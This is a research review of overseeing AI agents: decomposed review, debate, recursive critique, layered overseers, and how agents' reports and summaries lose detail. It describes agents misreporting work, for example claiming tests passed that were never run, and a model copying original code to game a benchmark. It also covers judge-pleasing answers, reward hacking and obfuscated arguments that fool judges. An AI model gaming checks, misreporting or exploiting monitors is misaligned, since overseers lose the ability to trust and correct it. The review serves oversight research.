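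The first two rows come from records of what participants did, and the rest are their own ratings. The last two differences were not statistically significant. Participants watched a short introduction to the tool and its recommended way of working, so some of the improvement may have come from the advice rather than the tool.

The study did not measure missed errors. Participants did not have to review the code, and the researchers checked only that it contained the changes reported as complete. Nine participants saw no difference between the conditions in how easy the agents' work was to verify, four said it was easier with ParallelPilot, and three said it was easier without it. One participant said that the tool's plan made them less likely to ask follow-up questions and "deeply inspect" the work.

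ParallelPilot's signals help people notice agents that have stopped or asked for help, but an agent that has made a silent mistake would appear as finished. Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool, and if they checked each task less carefully, more errors could have gone unnoticed.

The researchers asked participants whether their agents' work had overlapped or conflicted. They did not test for conflicts directly, although each project included two tasks that changed the same file and two in which one relied on the other. The average rating fell from 3.06 to 2.13 with ParallelPilot, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. A conflict like the one over prices would have affected these ratings only if someone had noticed it.

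## Does dividing a judgment into smaller ones keep its errors from growing?

A person with too many agents to supervise could divide up the checking as well as the work. Dividing the checking is a central idea in scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker reviewer judge work it could not judge unaided. A reviewer who can't judge a whole plan tree may still be able to judge one node, given trusted answers about its children.

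In the customer-records plan, three reviewers would each check one of steps 7, 8 and 9. A fourth would accept their verdicts and ask only whether those steps together would move the unpaid invoices. At the top, another reviewer would ask whether moving the contacts, orders and invoices would achieve the goal. No reviewer would consider more than one node and its three parts, even if the plan grew to 121 nodes. Lamport's numbered proofs let a reader check mathematics in much the same way. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described how to train models for such a tree. One model learns to imitate people doing small tasks, a second learns to imitate a person who passes parts of a task to the first, and each repetition adds a layer.

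The method works only if the parts add up to the whole, reviewers judge the leaf steps correctly, and the reviewers above them combine the answers correctly. If a single wrong "no" is enough to reject the plan, false alarms accumulate as in the baseline calculated earlier. With a 1% chance of error in each of 121 small judgments, a sound plan has a 70% chance of being rejected. Dividing the judgment helps only to the extent that it makes each small question easier.

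Errors barely grow with depth if each answer instead rests on three independent pieces of evidence and the majority decides. For example, to learn whether the export contains every invoice, reviewers could compare the number of invoices, the total amount owed and a random sample. Two of the three would have to be wrong to mislead the reviewer at the next level up. If each small judgment, including the one that combines the answers, has the same 1% error rate, the chance of a wrong answer stays at about 1% at every level. Whether errors grow with depth therefore depends largely on how the answers combine.

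### Hard leaves and faulty combinations

Some small questions remain hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree, and a misjudgment could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Dividing a judgment still helps if the smaller questions are easier than the original one, but the paper leaves open how often they are. In the customer-records plan, dividing the plan further won't show whether two records for Maria Lopez belong to the same customer.

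Finer division can also move errors to the step that combines the answers. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) varied how much of a value-added tax determination each model worker handled, and traced each of 219 wrong results to the earliest step that failed.

| Scope of each worker's task | Wrong results | Failed first at the jurisdiction | Failed first at another intermediate step | Failed first at the final synthesis |
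|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (S0) | 49 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| Wide (C1) | 56 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Intermediate (C2) | 34 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Intermediate (C3) | 34 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Narrow (C4) | 46 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

When tasks were narrowest, workers made few early errors, but the last worker had more pieces to reconcile and failed about twice as often as when tasks were of intermediate size. Although these workers were doing the job rather than reviewing it, the last one had much the same role as a reviewer who combines other people's verdicts.

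The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the answers. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), one small model's scores lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points under one rule and raised it by 6.7 points under another, both compared with a simple majority vote. The better rule let the model overturn the majority only with supporting evidence from the retrieved text. The figures are consistent with a test of 30 questions, so the differences would be only three answers and two answers, respectively.

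Dividing a judgment can also make a judge more cautious without making it more discerning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied claims with evidence on both sides, where models often gave a definite verdict although their instructions called for "conflicting". Having four models list the evidence for and against each claim before judging it corrected 88 of their 193 errors. But one model that corrected 17 errors this way also made 11 new ones by calling evidence conflicting when it should not have. Like the reviewers in Han and colleagues' experiment, it had partly shifted its verdicts in one direction.

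### Reading one path instead of the whole tree

Even if every small judgment is easy, a person may not have time for 121 of them. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to avoid most of that work. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides who is right. In the recursive version, the defender divides its claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

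*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The opponent says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

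A plan with a branching factor of three and four layers below the goal has 121 nodes. A path from the goal to a leaf step contains five of them, and the judge sees only 13, including the alternatives at each fork. Another layer would roughly triple the size of the tree but add only one node to the path.

This works only if the opponent can point to the flaw. Suppose one of the 81 leaf steps is wrong. An opponent who chooses the right branch 90% of the time at each fork reaches the flaw in 66% of debates, and one who guesses reaches it in 1.2%. When models searched long transcripts by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error, their accuracy was 3.4% because of similar wrong choices.

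### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), described a way for a dishonest debater to exploit this weakness. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and changed the rules to fix several problems, such as making debaters commit to explicit claims so they couldn't give evasive answers. But a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

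Their logical example shows how to build one. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, because if A is true, it can't imply something false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater then defends each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and as far as the opponent can tell, each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

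The same thing can happen with a single question about a number. A quick test can prove that a very large number has factors other than 1 and itself without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none below some value and none above it, and keep dividing the range in this way. The opponent knows that a factor exists, but finding it could take too long to be practical.

If a judge rejected every argument that might be obfuscated, it would also reject honest ones, because the two can look the same. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, so a judge who checks one will usually find no flaw, just as in an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano found that an honest argument about a physics problem had about 30 nodes when they had expanded less than half of it, and that the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to reach the right verdict.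 They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw, or if the argument would survive a few flaws.

Barnes argued that the problem also affects recursive decomposition without an opponent, because a division may include questions that the model can't answer. Such a division can look exactly like a good one unless someone checks the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano did not report how often obfuscation fooled judges, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

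### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this down the tree of claims, and the prover earns a reward for correctly identifying inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities. At the bottom, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probability.

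Suppose the prover divides a false claim into three parts, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each part a one-third chance of being false. The prover can't reliably say where that estimate is too high or too low, so it gains almost nothing from obfuscation. In the older form of debate, the opponent would have had to guess which part of the same argument was false.

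A dishonest estimator could spread small doubts over a sound argument. In a 100-step proof, for example, a 1% doubt about each step makes the whole more likely to fail than to hold. The prover earns little by correcting any one doubt, because each is only one percentage point too high. The method therefore requires stability, meaning that small errors about the parts can't cause a large error about the whole. A division is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly, the whole has at most a ρε chance of being judged wrongly, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

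When a claim needs all its b parts to be true, ρ equals b. If the majority of three pieces of evidence decides and all three agree, ρ is only 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies favor it has a ρ of 4, whether there are 30 studies or 300. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) connects stability to fractional block sensitivity, an established measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs can change its output.

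The main theorem concerns average rewards. Let L be the number of layers of branching, which is the plan's depth plus one. If an honest prover can answer every question in a stable division, its expected reward is at least

1/ρ^(L+1)

whatever the estimator does. Against a suitable estimator, a prover that answers a share p of questions correctly can expect at most

p/ρ^(L+1) + η

where η is a small margin that shrinks if the estimator uses more computation. Training for reward should therefore favor correct answers. The guarantee doesn't tell the judge whether any particular answer is right.

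Depth and branching both increase the computation needed for this guarantee. With four layers, an honest prover's guaranteed reward is 0.13 if ρ is 1.5 but 0.004 if ρ is 3. The margin η is useful only if it is smaller than this reward, and the proof's upper bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η². Raising ρ from 1.5 to 3 therefore increases that bound about 1,000-fold. Each extra branch per node increases it at least eightfold. The actual computation needed could be much lower.

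Most agent plans seem to be the demanding case, because one bad step can ruin the result. If every available way of dividing a sound plan is unstable, the method rejects the plan. Instability therefore raises the false rejection rate but doesn't lower the catch rate. Overlapping tests could make some claims about code more stable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to proof checkers.

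An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's present authors found and fixed the error. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to build one without the true answers. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test, using language models trained by reinforcement learning. They present it as a study of misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

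### Do debates help judges?

Most experiments on debate are much simpler than the theory. In these experiments, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds without dividing the question into a tree, so the number of rounds does not correspond to the depth of a plan. None of the experiments below varied the length, depth or branching of an agent's plan.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters had three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. People answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 60% when they saw only the question. Model judges scored 76% and 48%. In a setup called consultancy, where a single model argued for an assigned answer, people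 scored 78% and model judges 54%.

The debaters in that study could supply facts that the judge lacked. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine kinds of task, including mathematics and science questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Changing the number of rounds also had little effect.

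Results with more recent judges are also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure points of science and technology in three short rounds. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and chose the topics so that about half would start with a mistaken general belief.

| Judge | Setup | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
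|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

Debate helped people, but they still did only slightly better than chance. The third row matters most for plan trees because it tests whether a debate on one point helps people judge a neighboring one. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit transfers, but the p-value gives no real support for that, so a judge who has settled one branch may know little more about the next.

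The judge's ability seems to matter too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge's ability was above a certain level. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for the two stronger groups. Very weak judges may need help that leaves them less to decide.

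More rounds of debate may help when a debater has learned to exploit the judge. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) had models produce several answers to coding, puzzle and formal mathematics tasks and kept the one that did best with the judge. Choosing from ten answers raised accuracy by 20–40%, but in some settings selection came to favor answers that pleased the judge over correct ones. Adding rounds reduced this. By contrast, in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, choosing the best of several samples had little effect on the judge's accuracy.

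Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found a similar benefit in training on mathematics tasks. When researchers trained one model directly on a model judge's scores, the scores kept rising while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate could reduce this gap between scores and accuracy.

### Critiques of critiques

People can also judge criticism of the work instead of the work itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates. In the first stage, participants answered multiple-choice questions. In the next, others compared two answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. In later stages, participants compared two critiques, then two critiques of critiques.

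On school mathematics, accuracy rose across the stages of the chain from 66% to 83%, 91% and 94%. Much of that gain came from having more people work on each question. A majority vote among seven first answers, which takes about as much effort as the whole chain, scored 86%. A vote among critiques of critiques with the same total effort scored 91%, so the last stage added at most a few points.

The next experiment is closer to oversight of AI. Participants judged the work of two models that answered the questions better than they could. The table shows the participants' accuracy and, in parentheses, how it differed from the accuracy of the AI outputs they judged.

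| Task and model | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 53% (+7.0) | 56% (+8.6) | 55% (+3.9) |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 69% (+5.5) | 70% (+8.6) | 66% (+1.6) |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 59% (+7.0) | 67% (+5.5) | 64% (−0.8) |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 67% (+1.6) | 64% (−1.6) | 72% (+3.9) |

On average, people added 5.3 percentage points when they judged answers or critiques, but 2.2 points when they judged critiques of critiques. The percentages appear to come from sets of 64 questions, so a single question changes the result by 1.6 points. The experiment therefore can't show exactly where the benefit ends, but it gives little reason to expect the benefit to continue indefinitely.

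Models did worse at this than people. When Qwen2.5-14B compared one correct and one incorrect answer, it was right 55.5% of the time. Two stages later, with one correct and one incorrect input, it was right 52.3% of the time. When both inputs were wrong, it almost never reached the right answer. Adding stages didn't give the model a better way to find an error that every earlier stage had missed.

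### Layers of overseers

A chain of oversight can also use a different model at each stage. A trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modeled this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer has rating G at its job and the system it oversees has rating H at evading oversight, the overseer succeeds with probability

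1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The whole chain works only if every layer succeeds, so the chance that it works is the product of the layers' success probabilities. Adding layers makes each gap smaller but gives the chain more chances to fail.

For example, suppose the final system is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, and overseeing is the easier job, giving an overseer a 600-point advantage over a system of equal ability. The first overseer, working alone, has a 400-point disadvantage and succeeds 9% of the time. With two layers, each overseer has a 100-point advantage and succeeds 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. The chance that every layer succeeds peaks at about 62% with five or six layers, then falls to 58% with ten and 44% with twenty. If overseeing gives no advantage at equal ability, a single layer is best.

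Engels and colleagues applied the model to results from actual debates and estimated a 51.7% success rate for a 400-point gap in general ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that this was the highest rate among the four oversight games they studied. But a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while guessing almost never works in the other games, so the high ranking is weak evidence in debate's favor.

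Engels and colleagues simulated only single layers, then multiplied the success probabilities to calculate results for several layers. This assumes that success at one layer doesn't affect the next. But a model that got past its overseer would then oversee a stronger model, and it might let that model's errors through on purpose.

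## Do summaries keep what a reviewer needs to see?

Few overseers read everything they oversee. In a tree of reviewers, everyone above the lowest level relies on summaries from lower levels, and a developer who returns to a coding agent usually starts with its final message. These summaries help only if they keep the details that would change the reviewer's verdict. Most of the evidence concerns run length, though a study of book summaries involves several layers.

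### What agents leave out of their reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing reports with the logs of their tool calls in 5,851 sessions by real developers. On average, the reports did not mention 90.6% of the logged actions.

Recoverability is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A model read each report and listed the kinds of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. The researchers then scored each list against the log, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The average was 0.20, even though the score covered only the kinds of action and not which files they affected.

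Both results depend heavily on length, and the high average omission mostly shows that reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A reader who correctly inferred four of 59 actions, and nothing false, would score 2 × 4/(4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the median recoverability of 0.14. For omission, the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so even "I edited six files" counts as one. Four claims can therefore cover at most 7% of a 59-action log but 40% of a ten-action log. Omission varied with the number of actions and claims, but not with the number of turns in the session.

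How much an omission matters depends on what is missing. Coding agents read many files, and a reviewer loses little if the report skips most of them. But a report that leaves out one deletion can mislead even if it lists everything else. About 0.3% of the logged actions (1,148, or roughly one for every five sessions) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not measure how many of these appeared in the reports, so their averages can't show how often agents leave out something important.

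Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. In one, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers tried to measure how common this was by having a model check claims against the logs, but the method failed validation. On a sample of 99 claims, the model marked 67% as supported, while a person marked 36%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.185 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Overall, the model marked 35% of claims as unsupported. Because it marked far more claims as supported than the person did, the researchers treat this figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it.

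They also tested whether reports drift toward the agent's plan. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them. If it reports doing all three, the report matches the plan better than the log. Across 2,327 sessions, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55).

Part of that correlation comes from the formula. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains any sequence that the report shares with the plan, so the report can't match the plan better than the log does. When execution departs from the plan, the formula allows the report to match better but doesn't force it to. In the sessions that departed furthest, the reports tended to match the plan better than the logs did. Developers who use the plan as a guide to what happened could then wrongly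 take the report as confirmation that the agent followed the plan.

### Losing a detail layer by layer

In a deep plan, a reviewer at the top may read a recursive summary, a summary of other summaries. If a detail survives each layer of summarizing with probability p, it survives L layers with probability p^L. With p = 0.8, the detail survives three layers 51% of the time and five layers 33% of the time. In the customer-records plan, the reviewer would see that two people called Maria Lopez had been merged only if that detail survived the summary of the contacts branch and then the summary of the whole migration.

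This doesn't automatically favor wide, shallow plans. With fewer layers, each summary has to compress more text, so p would probably be lower.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built such a system with the now-obsolete GPT-3. It divided each book into about 200 passages, summarized each one, and then summarized groups of summaries until one remained. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven totaling 692, and finally one of 116.

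For the main test, people read 40 popular new books and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5 and more than 5% scored 6, but on average they scored well below summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. The raters at each level compared a summary only with the text the model received, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could score well. Reviewers who check each layer only against the one below would miss errors carried up from lower layers in the same way.

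In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, described it as a marriage proposal. The researchers also note that summaries could lose a theme that doesn't look important in any single passage, such as resentment that builds through small signs across many chapters. When the input summaries were less coherent, raters also agreed less about which new summary was better, so poor summaries can make the next layer harder to review as well as less accurate.

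Wu and colleagues also had another model answer questions about books and films from the summaries. Its answers overlapped more with the correct ones when it read the layer just below the top (21.0) than when it read only the final summary (18.5). This fits with details disappearing at each layer, but the lower layer also contained more text. The researchers did not track individual details from layer to layer, so their results don't give a value for p.

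In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked whether particular details survived in summaries. When an agent's transcript grows too long for its model to read, the software running the agent usually replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. On a long task this happens repeatedly, and each new summary draws on the last. The researchers asked agents to rebuild software under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They then counted the rules missing from each summary.

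| Summary | Rules missing (of 3) | Share of rules kept | Share expected if each summary lost as much as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% (fitted) |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | less than 0.01% |

The formula with a constant p predicts far too much loss. Between the first and tenth summaries, the share of rules kept fell by only about 7% with each new summary. One reason may be that a rule prominent enough to reach the first summary is easy to copy into the next. The models also differed greatly, with an average of 2.73 rules missing from GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries and 0.51 from Claude Opus 4.6's. Only runs with many summaries contribute to the later rows, so the mix of models may change down the table.

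A chain of this kind is also an easier test than a tree, because each new summary can be as long as the last. In the book experiment, each layer usually had to be five to ten times shorter than its input. The formula may be less pessimistic for a tree, but nobody seems to have tested it by following the same details up through several levels of an agent's plan.

### Which details disappear?

Summaries lose some kinds of detail much more often than others. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If each later summary lost the same shares, 83% of the instructions about what to build would survive three summaries, but only 25% of those about what to leave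 alone would.

To recognize a violation, a reviewer needs to see the instructions about what to leave alone. These disappear from summaries, perhaps because the agent can often continue without them. The agent can also recover what it was building from its own files, but a user's prohibition may exist only in the conversation. In the experiments, the two models with the largest context windows did about as well on their tasks when compaction happened more often, so good task results don't show that the summaries preserved the rules.

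Other studies report very different retention rates. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), models kept only 17% of users' constraints on one test suite. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that each time most models rewrote their working notes during data analysis, they kept 92–100% of the values they had computed. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact numbers and exceptions to rules are among the first things a summary loses. These results are compatible if models keep the numbers they still need and drop those that matter only to someone else.

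Summaries are also usually written before the reviewer knows what to ask. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and explained that they would later ask only whether particular items were on it. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a data structure designed for such questions, did much better in the same amount of space. The test is unusually demanding because almost any list that long is hard to summarize in prose, but a reviewer who asks whether an agent changed a particular customer's record is asking the same kind of question.

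Wu and colleagues found that summaries were more likely to contain the answer to a question when the model knew the question in advance. On a sample of 100 questions about books and films, ordinary final summaries contained the correct answer to 10. This rose to 29 when the model saw the question at every step of summarizing. The researchers judged the answers themselves, and the method requires summarizing the whole text again for every question.

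A summary can also change how a reviewer interprets the facts it keeps. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the record in a new voice, which can make a doubtful matter seem settled. For example, "Merged 214 duplicate customers" omits the fact that the agent was unsure about some of them.

### Summaries with the evidence attached

One alternative is to organize the original evidence instead of replacing it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this with an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Their method cuts an agent's transcript into small pieces, such as a paragraph of a reply or a tool call with its result, then labels each piece and records its original position. It groups the pieces by what the user asked, what the agent did and what it reported back, then arranges these groups by task and links tasks that refer to one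 another.

For program code, the method similarly groups the conditions, operations and results that belong together and links functions that call each other. Fixed rules build the graph, so no model paraphrases the evidence. The reviewing model reads the original text in rearranged form, but sees only selected parts of large code projects.

The researchers tested the graph on AgentMonBench, which has three sets of 100 cases:

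- SpecGAP removes requirements from a program's documentation. The reviewer must find important behavior in the code that the documentation no longer specifies.
- SilentSwap makes five changes to each program that contradict its documentation but pass the existing tests. One changes a scoring rule from exact matches to similar meanings.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The reviewer must identify the decision that most needed the user's attention.

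The table gives one of the three measures for each set, all on a scale from 0 to 1. "Raw" means the model worked from the original code or transcript.

| Reviewer | SpecGAP, unspecified behavior found: raw | Graph | SilentSwap, changed code located: raw | Graph | FeedbackTrace, decision identified: raw | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 | 0.326 | 0.403 | 0.455 | 0.460 | 0.485 |
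| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 | 0.392 | 0.417 | 0.623 | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 | 0.505 | 0.464 | 0.671 | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.425 | 0.378 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.262 | 0.492 | 0.415 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 | 0.218 | 0.288 | 0.408 | 0.258 | 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.681 | 0.420 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 | 0.526 | 0.560 | 0.708 | 0.443 | 0.518 |

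Across all nine measures and eight models, the graph raised 67 of 72 scores, left one unchanged and lowered four. The four declines were small, two for Terra on FeedbackTrace and two for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on SpecGAP. The graph helped every model locate evidence, a task that fixed rules could score. Its effect on understanding is less certain, because two model judges scored those answers and disagreed in 8 of 48 comparisons about whether the graph had helped.

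Those tests included only cases with something to find. In a separate test, three models judged 50 cases from each set that contained a decision worth raising and 50 others that did not. The next table gives their informedness (J).

| Reviewer | SpecGAP: raw | Graph | SilentSwap: raw | Graph | FeedbackTrace: raw | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
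| Kimi K3 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

Reading the raw FeedbackTrace transcripts, these reviewers could barely tell sessions with a decision worth raising from sessions without one. With the graph, GLM-5.3 caught 54% of the sessions that had such a decision, up from 46%, and its false alarms fell from 36% to 16%. Luna still raised false alarms in 84% of sessions, down from 88%.

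When the researchers presented the same groups of evidence as a flat list instead of arranging them by task, scores for identifying the decision in FeedbackTrace fell by 0.020 for Luna, 0.080 for Kimi K3 and 0.115 for GLM-5.3. This is similar to flattening a plan of depth one into a plain list, but the flat version also lost the links between tasks, so the arrangement by task may not explain the whole difference.

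The graph reduced the problem of length but did not remove it. Given raw FeedbackTrace transcripts, three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of cases in the shortest third and 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. Each third contained different cases, so length may not be the only cause of the decline.

Showing reviewers the right evidence was often not enough. In SpecGAP and SilentSwap, between 69% and 81% of the failures that Sun and colleagues analyzed occurred after the model had seen the relevant code. In FeedbackTrace, all the analyzed failures occurred with the relevant events in view. Similarly, people caught no more wrong answers with the interface that linked an agent's claims to its transcript than without it.

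In one demonstration, the coding agent Codex had to speed up an experiment and confirm that it could still reach an outside service. Four checks passed, and Codex reported success. When software based on the graph prompted it to inspect the records, Codex found that the checks had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. The summary "four of four checks passed" was true, but it didn't show that the service could be reached. The researchers ran each of the five cases in the demonstration only once with the software and once without it, so they can't show how often it helps.

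### When leaving out detail helps

A reviewer with thousands of runs may not know what kind of misbehavior to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses summaries to find it. A model describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent purpose, without file names or other task details. The software places similar descriptions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group of runs has many more actions than the others. The reviewer can then click a point to read the original action.

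When summaries leave out the details, the same trick looks alike in different projects. In Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite missing code, Hodoscope highlighted a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked through the project's history and copied the original code. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

The researchers measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehavior, and averaged the results over ten trials.

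| Test | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without summaries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

On SWE-bench, where another model had exploited the project history, the method without summaries was no better than reading at random. The raw actions probably clustered by project instead of by behavior.

Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group, and it may miss misbehavior that is very rare or equally common in every group. The researchers measured how soon a reviewer finds one bad action, not what share of them the reviewer catches. The method is also poorly suited to judging a single action, because a summary such as "Merged duplicate records, for cleaner data" would fit both a correct merge and the mistaken merge of the two Maria Lopezes.

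### When does a reviewer need the original record?

A reviewer can learn from a summary what the agent was trying to do, which branches it says it has finished, and where to look first. A mistake about any of these usually just delays a reviewer who can open the underlying record. But the reviewer needs the original evidence to decide whether the tests ran, whether the agent obeyed a prohibition, or whether two records belong to one person.

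Reviewers also need the original record to establish that something did not happen. Suppose one session in five includes a deletion, and agents mention deletions only as often as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that they mention actions in general. A report that mentions no deletion would then lower the chance that one occurred from 20% to just 18%. If agents mentioned nine deletions in ten, the chance would fall to 2%. A reviewer therefore can't interpret the absence of an action from a report without knowing how reliably agents report that kind of action.

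Some of the most important evidence is short enough to show without summarizing. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that extracting users' constraints in a separate step and keeping them in view preserved most of them. A program could also copy irreversible commands from the log into the reports. At the rate seen in the coding sessions, this would add about one line for every five reports, but it would miss a deletion hidden inside a script.

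## Does limiting the depth of a plan make it easier to oversee?

A depth cap limits the levels of subgoals in a plan, or the levels of agents that hand work to other agents. It might seem safer because each layer is another place where a handoff or summary can lose a detail. Two other rules also divide oversight into smaller pieces, but they don't change the plan's shape.

| Rule | In the customer-records plan | What it leaves unlimited |
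|---|---|---|
| Subgoal cap | The agent may not split step 8 into smaller steps | The number of steps under each subgoal |
| Delegation cap | The agent moving the invoices may not give step 8 to another agent | The subgoals that each agent plans for itself |
| Small review unit | The reviewer judges two planned steps at a time | The shape and length of the plan |
| Checkpoint | The agent stops after every third step so that someone can check the results | What the agent does between stops |

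Evidence for one of these rules doesn't necessarily support another. Han and colleagues found that models judged one or two planned actions better than eight, but a reviewer can review even a deep plan one or two actions at a time. Checkpoints show the reviewer real results rather than planned actions, but only after the steps have taken effect.

### Sixty-four steps in three shapes

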